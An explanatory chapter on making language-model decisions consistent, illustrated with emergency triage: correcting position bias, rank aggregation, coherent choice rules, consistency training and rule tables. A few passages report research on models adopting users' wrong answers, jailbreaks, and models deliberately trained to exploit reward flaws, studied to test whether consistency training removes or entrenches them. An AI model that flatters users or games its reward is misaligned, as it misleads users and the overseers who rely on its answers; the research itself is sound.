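When the model compares two patients, the developer can run the comparison with the notes in both orders and average the results. Suppose coming first adds 0.8 to a patient's log-odds of being chosen, and the model otherwise favours C over B by 0.3. With B first, the log-odds of choosing B are $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. With C first, the log-odds of choosing C are $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. The model picks the first patient both times, and many programs would record a tie. Half the difference, calculated as in the attributions for direct comparisons, is $(1.1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.3$. This is the preference for C with the order effect removed, and it corresponds to a 57% probability of choosing C.

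*LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) used this correction with seven models, all now old, that sorted 100 search results by relevance. The correction improved the top ten results for every model, by 1.3 to 4.2 points on a scale where a perfect order scores 100.

They also tried adding an example to the prompt, which showed the same pair in both orders with the same winner. Used on its own, the example made the results slightly worse for two models. GPT-4 had been almost neutral between the positions, but with the example its average logits corresponded to a preference of about 90% for the first position. Developers who ask a model to ignore the order should therefore test whether its answers still depend on it.

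### Repairing contradictory comparisons

Averaging can't remove contradictions that the model repeats every time. Rank aggregation looks for the order that best fits all the answers, including the contradictory ones. In the *Borda count*, each ranking gives a patient one point for every patient below them, and the program adds up the points. If three wordings produce the orders A–C–B, A–B–C and C–A–B, A gets 5 points, C gets 3 and B gets 1. With pairwise answers, this means counting each patient's wins.

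Counting wins treats all opponents alike. *Rank Centrality*, which Sahand Negahban, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah proposed in 2012, gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. The method can be pictured as a marker moving from patient to patient. At each step, the marker picks one of the other patients at random and moves there with the probability that the model ranks that patient above the current one; otherwise it stays. A patient's score is the long-run share of time that the marker spends on them.

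In the earlier queue of five, A beat everyone, so the marker would reach him and never leave. Among the other four, C beat B and the man with the cut hand (D), B beat D and the child with a fever (E), D beat E, and E beat C. For the shares to stay constant, the marker must arrive at each patient as often as it leaves, which gives

$$\pi_C = \pi_B + \pi_D, \qquad \pi_B = \pi_D + \pi_E, \qquad 2\pi_D = \pi_E, \qquad 2\pi_E = \pi_C.$$

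The solution is 0.4 for C, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for E and 0.1 for D. Rank Centrality therefore breaks both of the ties that counting wins had left, between C and B and between D and E. It puts the child (E) ahead of the man with the cut (D), although the assistant chose the man when it compared them directly. The child ranks higher because of the win over C, the strongest of the four. But both circles in this queue depend on that one answer, so it may well be a mistake, and the method has given it extra weight.

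Zeng and colleagues used rank aggregation to combine whole lists from different prompts or models. They tried the Borda count and MC4, which uses a similar random walk but moves from one item to another if most lists rank the second item higher. Combining six models gave a better top ten than the best single model in all four of their settings, though by no more than about one point. Combining models is still useful for a developer who doesn't know in advance which one is best. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of lists, but the models can run at the same time.

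The evidence for stability is weaker than the paper claims. Each model sorted the results from ten random starting orders, and Zeng and colleagues measured how much the final lists varied. The Borda count varied less than any single model with Heapsort, which compares items across the list, but more than five of the six models with Bubblesort, which only swaps neighbours. This is probably because the lists being combined all began from the same starting order, so they shared the error it introduced and combining them couldn't remove it.

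Bubblesort is particularly sensitive to the starting order because one wrong answer can stop an item from moving up. When Zeng and colleagues started from a reversed list, one small model's score fell from 65 to 42 with Bubblesort, but only from 68 to 66 with Heapsort. In an emergency department, the starting order would probably be the order of arrival, so a seriously ill patient who arrived late could stay at the bottom of the list.

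#### Coherent by construction

A developer can also choose a rule that can't produce incoherent choices whatever the model answers. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, compared two such rules for a car assistant that reminds drivers what to bring, such as an umbrella on the way to a park in the rain. One gives each object a point for every object it beats and half a point for every tie:

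$$\text{score}(x) = \bigl|\{y : x \succ y\}\bigr| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\{y : x \sim y\}\bigr|$$

The assistant then picks the highest-scoring object available. Its choices are coherent because the program calculates the scores once, over all 40 possible objects, and doesn't change them when some objects are missing. A hospital can't fix its set of patients in advance, so a new arrival can still change the order of those already waiting.

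The other rule treats all objects in a circle as tied, along with any that overlapping circles link to them. In the queue of five, this puts A first and ties everyone else, because of the one answer that put the child ahead of C.

In the study, the rule also merged the 40 objects into about two groups for GPT-4 and Gemini, and nearly always into one for Llama 2. The user whose preferences served as the standard distinguished three or four groups. With GPT-4, the rule preserved only 14% of that user's strict preferences, compared with 85% for the scoring rule and 80% for asking about each pair directly.

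Karnysheva and colleagues nevertheless recommend the tying rule when ties matter as much as preferences, because it came closest to the user on a distance that counts a wrongly tied pair as half an error. But Llama 2, with nearly everything tied, got a distance of 177, better than the 242 to 254 that the scoring rule got with any model. A measure on which an assistant can do well while hardly distinguishing anything is a poor basis for choosing a rule. The models date from 2023, but the weakness is in the rule and would appear with any model that gives a few circular answers.

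None of these repairs explains why a patient ranks where they do. The explanation "She won three of four comparisons" is faithful, but it doesn't mention her asthma. The repairs also don't help with prices or risks, where the amounts have to agree as well as the order.

### Training for consistency

Aggregation happens after the model has answered. Training can change the answers themselves. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show that many training methods fit one formula. Besides its usual objective $\mathcal{L}$, the model maximises a consistency term,

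$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\lambda$ for the weight of the consistency term. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to two related inputs fit together, and −1 if they don't. For two wordings of patient B's note, fitting together means the same urgency level. Without $\mathcal{L}$, the model could reach the maximum by calling everyone urgent.

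Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist users' suggestions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. A model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' wrong answers without reducing its accuracy on ordinary questions. The method could teach a triage assistant to ignore "I think she can wait" in a nurse's note, but this may not be desirable, because an experienced nurse's impression is also evidence.

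The method assumes that the answer to the plain question is good. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) instead use the majority answer across 4 to 15 wordings as the target, and skip cases without a strict majority. Over 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average and a standard accuracy score by 8.9%, although the training data did not mark which answers were correct. If most wordings of a question lead to the wrong answer, however, this training makes the model give wrong answers more consistently.

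In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested this danger on a larger scale by applying seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given unwanted behaviors. The training generally suppressed some of these behaviors, such as exploiting flaws in the reward, but strengthened the tendency to agree with users. Irpan and colleagues had reduced that same tendency, so the outcome seems to depend on where the target answers come from.

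Ordinary training can also improve stability. In *Beyond Compression* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was given three paraphrases of each maths problem and allowed 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The share of problems it could solve under all three rose from 33% to 87% during post-training. A 7-billion-parameter maths model never exceeded about 20%. Developers should therefore compare consistency training with using a better-trained model.

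#### Losing sensitivity

The greatest risk is that the model learns to ignore a whole kind of input, including the cases where it matters. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measured this on a task where the right answer is provable. A small neural network had to pick the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a graph. Attaching extra points through a single link can't change the answer for the original graph, but attaching them through two links can. Dong and Qin trained the network to ignore single-link attachments.

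| | Before training | After training (three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed when it shouldn't (single-link attachment) | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Answer responded when it should (two-link attachment) | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Answer responded when it should (changed cost inside the graph) | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly changed. A tester who checked sensitivity only by changing costs inside the graph would have concluded that the training had done no harm. The networks were tiny and didn't process language, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but the lesson for test design probably does. Suppose a developer trains the triage assistant to ignore added sentences about relatives and handbags. The assistant may then show perfect sensitivity to edits of a blood pressure already in the note, yet have learned to overlook anything at the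 end of a note. To detect this, the tester also has to add sentences that matter, such as "She has just stopped responding."

Careless paraphrases can cause the same damage. *Vernier* (2026) notes that the changes used in this kind of training usually preserve the right answer only approximately. In Kunievsky and Evans's experiment, 12.5% of the paraphrases were not accepted by one or both of the two people who checked them. Training on paraphrases like these would reward a model for ignoring some real differences.

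Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* by labelling about 2,500 pairs of prompts that they built to differ only in race or gender. Each label records whether the difference should affect the answer. The training rewards equal treatment only for pairs where it shouldn't, and the evaluation tests the other pairs separately. They report that differences in answer quality shrank while the model continued to adapt where gender or race was relevant. A hospital would need the same kind of labels, because a patient's sex is irrelevant to a cut hand but relevant to abdominal pain, which could come from a pregnancy.

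Consistency training could in principle improve explanations too. Pres and colleagues suggest applying the formula to a model's descriptions of itself, using $\phi$ to check whether they match its behaviour. An assistant that cites patient A's blood pressure but really responds to his worried family can become consistent by citing the family or by basing its decision on blood pressure. Both changes satisfy the formula, so the developer has to choose between them.

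### Splitting the work

Dong and Qin also avoided the loss by dividing each graph into parts whose answers can't affect one another and running the original network on each part separately. All the observed violations disappeared, and accuracy and both kinds of response stayed as high as before. This required knowing how the task divides into such parts.

For a decision model, the natural division is between reading and deciding. The language model reads the note and fills in a form, and a short program with written rules computes the urgency. One kind of rule is the table used in DEX, the decision method mentioned at the beginning. A very small one for triage might be:

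| | Breathing normal | Breathing laboured | Breathing failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circulation normal** | non-urgent | urgent | immediate |
| **Circulation poor** | urgent | urgent | immediate |
| **Shock** | immediate | immediate | immediate |

The table covers every combination, so the program always returns a level. The table is also monotonic, meaning that a worse finding never lowers the urgency. A program can prove this by checking the 12 pairs of neighbouring cells, whereas someone testing a language model alone can only try examples. The decisions are also coherent, because every patient gets a level from the same table and the levels have a fixed order.

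The explanations are faithful to the rules by construction. Patient A is in shock, and the bottom row contains only "immediate", so the program can correctly state that he needs immediate care whatever his breathing is like. It can also give an exact counterfactual, such as "With normal breathing and only poor circulation, he would have been urgent." Patient B's breathing is laboured, so according to the table she is urgent unless she is in shock. Her note doesn't record whether she is, so someone should take her blood pressure.

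The table has no place for pain, so Patient C, who probably has a broken hip, comes out as non-urgent if her breathing is normal. That is a bad rule, but a doctor can find it by reading nine cells and correct it for every future patient.

#### What the language model can still get wrong

The guarantees apply only after the form is filled in. If the nurse writes "sweaty and cold, 68 over 40" and the model enters "poor" instead of "shock", patient A drops to urgent. The table has worked correctly and the explanation is faithful to the rules, but it rests on a false finding. Monotonicity can also fail, because a note describing a sicker patient can lead to a milder entry. If each of ten entries has an independent 98% chance of staying the same when the note is reworded, only about 82% of forms stay entirely the same, though not every changed entry changes the decision.

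These errors are easier to handle than errors of judgement. The note either gives a systolic pressure of 68 or it doesn't, so a tester can measure the error rate for each entry without asking doctors to agree on urgency. The nurse can also see a wrong entry, such as "circulation: poor", on the screen and correct it. It helps if the model copies out the number and the program decides what counts as shock, because copying leaves less room for interpretation. A sentence about a worried family then has no entry of its own on the form, although it could still influence a vague entry such as "general condition".

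#### Language models as builders of rules

A language model can also help write the rules. When Bohanec and colleagues had chatbots go through the whole DEX process, the chatbots proposed valid rule tables, though at first only when told that the tables had to be complete and monotonic. But the proposed preferences came from many documents, and a particular hospital may have different ones. In another session, ChatGPT wrote out a weighted sum correctly but gave the result as 3.15 instead of 3.2. Bohanec and colleagues therefore advise leaving the calculation to dedicated software.

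Radovanović, Delibašić and colleagues followed this division in *LLM + DEX* to predict injuries at a Serbian ski resort. GPT-4o chose five to seven attributes, such as temperature and the number of skiers, and grouped them into a hierarchy. A program then learned the rule tables from five seasons of data and corrected any rule that wasn't monotonic. The resulting models assigned 64% to 66% of days to the correct one of three injury classes. A random forest, which is much less readable, got 66%, and the differences were well within the variation between test runs. Using readable rules therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all on this task. But the inputs were already numbers, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would extract them from text.

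#### Arguments instead of tables

Rule tables grow quickly, since ten facts with three values each have 59,049 combinations. DEX keeps them small by combining a few attributes at a time. Another approach lets the language model choose the relevant considerations for each case. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), the model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formal rule computes the verdict from them. According to *MArgE* (2025), each argument in this framework has a starting score, and the system accepts the claim if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5.

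One common rule, DF-QuAD, first combines arguments on the same side. Supporting arguments with strengths $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have a joint strength of $1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots$, and the same formula applies to opposing arguments. The claim's score then moves from its starting value $t$ to $t + (1 - t)d$ if the supporting side is stronger by $d$, or to $t - td$ if the opposing side is stronger by $d$.

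Suppose the claim "Patient A needs immediate care" starts with a strength of 0.5. Two arguments support it: his low blood pressure, with a strength of 0.8, and his cold skin, with 0.5. Their combined strength is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. An opposing argument, that he is talking normally, has a strength of 0.3. The claim's final strength is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 0.80$. If the nurse finds that the cuff had slipped and removes the blood pressure argument, the claim's strength falls to 0.60 and the system still accepts it. If she also finds that his skin is warm and removes that argument, the strength falls to 0.35 and the system rejects the claim.

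The nurse can challenge a reason and see exactly how that affects the verdict. Strengthening a supporting argument never weakens the claim, so this part is monotonic. But the arguments and their scores still come from the language model, and the graph doesn't show why blood pressure got 0.8. If a rewording produces different arguments, the verdict may flip, and a fact that the model never turns into an argument has no effect.

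Every explicit model has a version of that last problem. A form with entries for breathing and circulation has no place for "he has just swallowed a whole packet of tablets". A hospital could therefore run the direct assistant alongside the rules and call a doctor whenever the assistant rates a case as more urgent than the rules do. That would catch some emergencies that the form leaves out, but it would also lead to extra calls when the assistant rates the urgency too high.
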